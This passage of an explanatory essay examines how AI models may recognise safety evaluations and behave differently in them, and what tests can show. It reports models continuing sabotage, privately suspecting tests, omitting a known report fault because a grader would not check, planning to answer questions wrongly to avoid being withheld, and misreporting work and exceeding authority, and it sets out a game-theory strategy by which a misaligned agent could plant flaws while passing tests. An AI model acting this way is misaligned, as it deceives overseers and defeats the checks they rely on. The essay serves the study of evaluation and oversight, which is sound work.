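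In the second evaluation, the institute started Opus 5 partway through a job in which the model had apparently already begun to sabotage the research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts, about 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5. The institute would not conclude from this that Opus 5 behaves as well in real use, because there is some evidence that models can act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it.

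Some of that evidence comes from the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, gives an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one case, the model noticed while auditing expenses that two rules would charge the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care, though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included both charges but did not mention the overlap.

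Anthropic used the tool mainly on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, so such cases are probably much rarer in ordinary work. The descriptions may also be wrong. Still, the case is close to what apparent faithfulness would look like in an office, where an agent leaves a small fault in a report because the likely reader won't check.

Anthropic reviewed 850 Opus 5 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and research skill. In 16 of them, the model found a way to score extra points but decided not to use it, because it considered that gaming the test or contrary to the purpose of the task. A faithful agent would do the same, but so would an agent that suspected the developer was testing its honesty. An earlier model, Claude 3.7, planned to answer some biology questions wrongly because a high score would supposedly prevent its release. It then reasoned that the real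 test might be whether it followed instructions, and gave the correct answers.

Developers can partly test whether a model's awareness of being tested improves its conduct by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is testing it. But looking for signs of a test may also be one way it recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would look for them with real users too.

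*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model. It also points out that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions. Measurements of awareness also depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that changing which model generated the examples of real use could change which models ranked as most aware. Questions that brought out one model's ability to recognize evaluations worked little better than chance on others. Percentages for models tested in different ways are therefore hard to compare.

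### How a strategic agent would respond

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how much a test can show about an agent that adapts to it. In their example, a company runs a coding agent on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no security flaw in the results, uses the agent for 10,000 real jobs. Before testing, the company considers the agent equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned agent always writes secure code.

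A simple argument for safety assumes that a misaligned agent plants a flaw in a fixed 1% of its work. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests is then about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would make the company almost certain that the agent is aligned. A strategic agent would choose its own rate, however. If it cannot tell tests from jobs, gains 1 from each flaw in real use and neither gains nor loses by writing secure code, it maximises

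(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × *p*

where *p* is the chance that it plants a flaw in any one piece of work. The best choice is 1 in 1,001. The agent then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and plants about 10 flaws if it does. After a pass, the chance that the company has a misaligned agent is still about 27%.

The table extends this example to agents that can sometimes tell where they are. The proportions in the third and fourth rows are illustrative.

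| Misaligned agent | Chance of passing all tests | Flaws in real use after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real jobs | 37% | 10 |
| Recognises nine tests in ten as tests | 37% | 100 |
| Recognises one real job in a hundred as real | 100% | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 |

An agent that recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests as tests behaves well in those 900, so only the other 100 check whether it is faithful. Adding more tests that it can recognise would achieve nothing. The company would do better to spend the money on making a smaller number of tests convincing.

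An agent that occasionally knows it is doing a real job can wait until it is certain before planting a flaw, so more tests don't help here either. With 1,000 tests, waiting becomes the agent's best strategy once more than about one real job in 1,000 is unmistakably real. With 10,000 tests, the threshold drops to about one in 10,000. The company could remove the signs that distinguish real jobs, or put the same signs in its tests.

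When the agent can't tell tests from jobs, more tests reduce the damage. With 10,000 tests, the agent would plant a flaw in only about one of every 10,000 jobs. It would still pass 37% of the time, because it loses nothing by writing secure code. In the similar model by Chen and colleagues, more tests lowered the chance of passing because a misaligned agent was worse off when it behaved well.

Both calculations assume that the company recognises every flaw. If it cannot detect some flaws, a misaligned agent in this model never writes fully secure code, because it can plant one of those at no risk. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading such results as predictions, and their agent is more calculating than today's models appear to be. Their model is more useful for finding the assumptions behind a claim that a tested agent is safe. The 1-in-23,000 figure, for example, depended entirely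 on the assumption that the agent would not adapt.

### Making tests resemble real use

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), summarising work by Souly and colleagues, divides realism into two parts. A model may notice that a simulated office is unconvincing, for instance because its files are too tidy, or that only a tester would set the task. Better simulation can fix the files, but an unguarded password to every server will look suspicious however convincing the office is.

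Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. The same paper cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic test environments and fewer hints to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. If the agents were less likely to recognise the realistic tests, much of the earlier sabotage was probably a response to the artificial setup. A company that relied on the unrealistic tests might have rejected faithful agents.

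Developers have also begun to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI describes taking past conversations with users, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next reply. Because the user's messages are real, they contain few signs of a staged test. In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI used this method to predict how often different kinds of misconduct would occur after release. The paper reports that where a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were correct 54% of the time, which is about chance level.

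The method is weakest at finding faults that are rare but severe, and OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* recommends traditional tests for these. A model that does something catastrophic in one reply out of 100,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 simulated replies, and most smaller simulations would miss it. Past conversations also give a model few chances to do something like seize a server. Long agentic jobs are harder to replay, because a new agent's first action may change everything that follows. One compromise is to replay a real job up to some point and then add a test.

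Kovařík and colleagues expect better AI to help both to create convincing tests and to recognise them, and they leave open which will improve faster. Opus 5's 95% accuracy suggests that recognition is currently ahead, at least when someone asks the model to compare examples. In ordinary use, nobody asks the agent to do this, and it has no second example for comparison.

### After a failed test

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting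 its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which it does not name.

The faults may have been connected to an improvement in the model's persistence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised conduct. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, so judging agents by the tasks they finish will favour it. But the same agent may also keep going when it should stop to ask permission, and OpenAI's tests examined this directly.

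After a model fails a test, the test's usefulness depends on what the developer does next. If a developer considers a new model 40% likely to be unfaithful, a pass on the held-out check described earlier lowers that probability to 17%, while a failure raises it to 90%.

If a developer discards every model that fails, the check stays as informative as before, as long as the next model has a different origin. If that model passes, the chance that it is unfaithful is again 17%. Discarding failures has the same advantage and the same limit in MacDermott's example. A replacement built from the same data and rewards may have the same fault, so its starting chance of being unfaithful is higher than 40%.

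Suppose the developer instead trains the failed model until it passes. If the training makes an unfaithful model faithful half the time and otherwise only teaches it to pass, the model still has a 45% chance of being unfaithful when it passes, which is higher than before anyone tested it. Training would have to make about four out of five unfaithful models faithful for a pass to give the same assurance as a pass on the first attempt. The developer usually can't use the check it trained on to measure how many unfaithful models the training makes faithful.

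Discarding a leading model is expensive, and a developer can often learn from a failure without training on the test. If the model exceeded its authority because training rewarded only finished jobs, the developer could change the reward so that asking permission doesn't lower it, then retrain from a version saved before the fault appeared. The developer should then test the new model with a held-out check that played no part in the diagnosis. Once a failed test has guided the changes, passing it mainly shows that the model has stopped making a mistake the developer already knew about.
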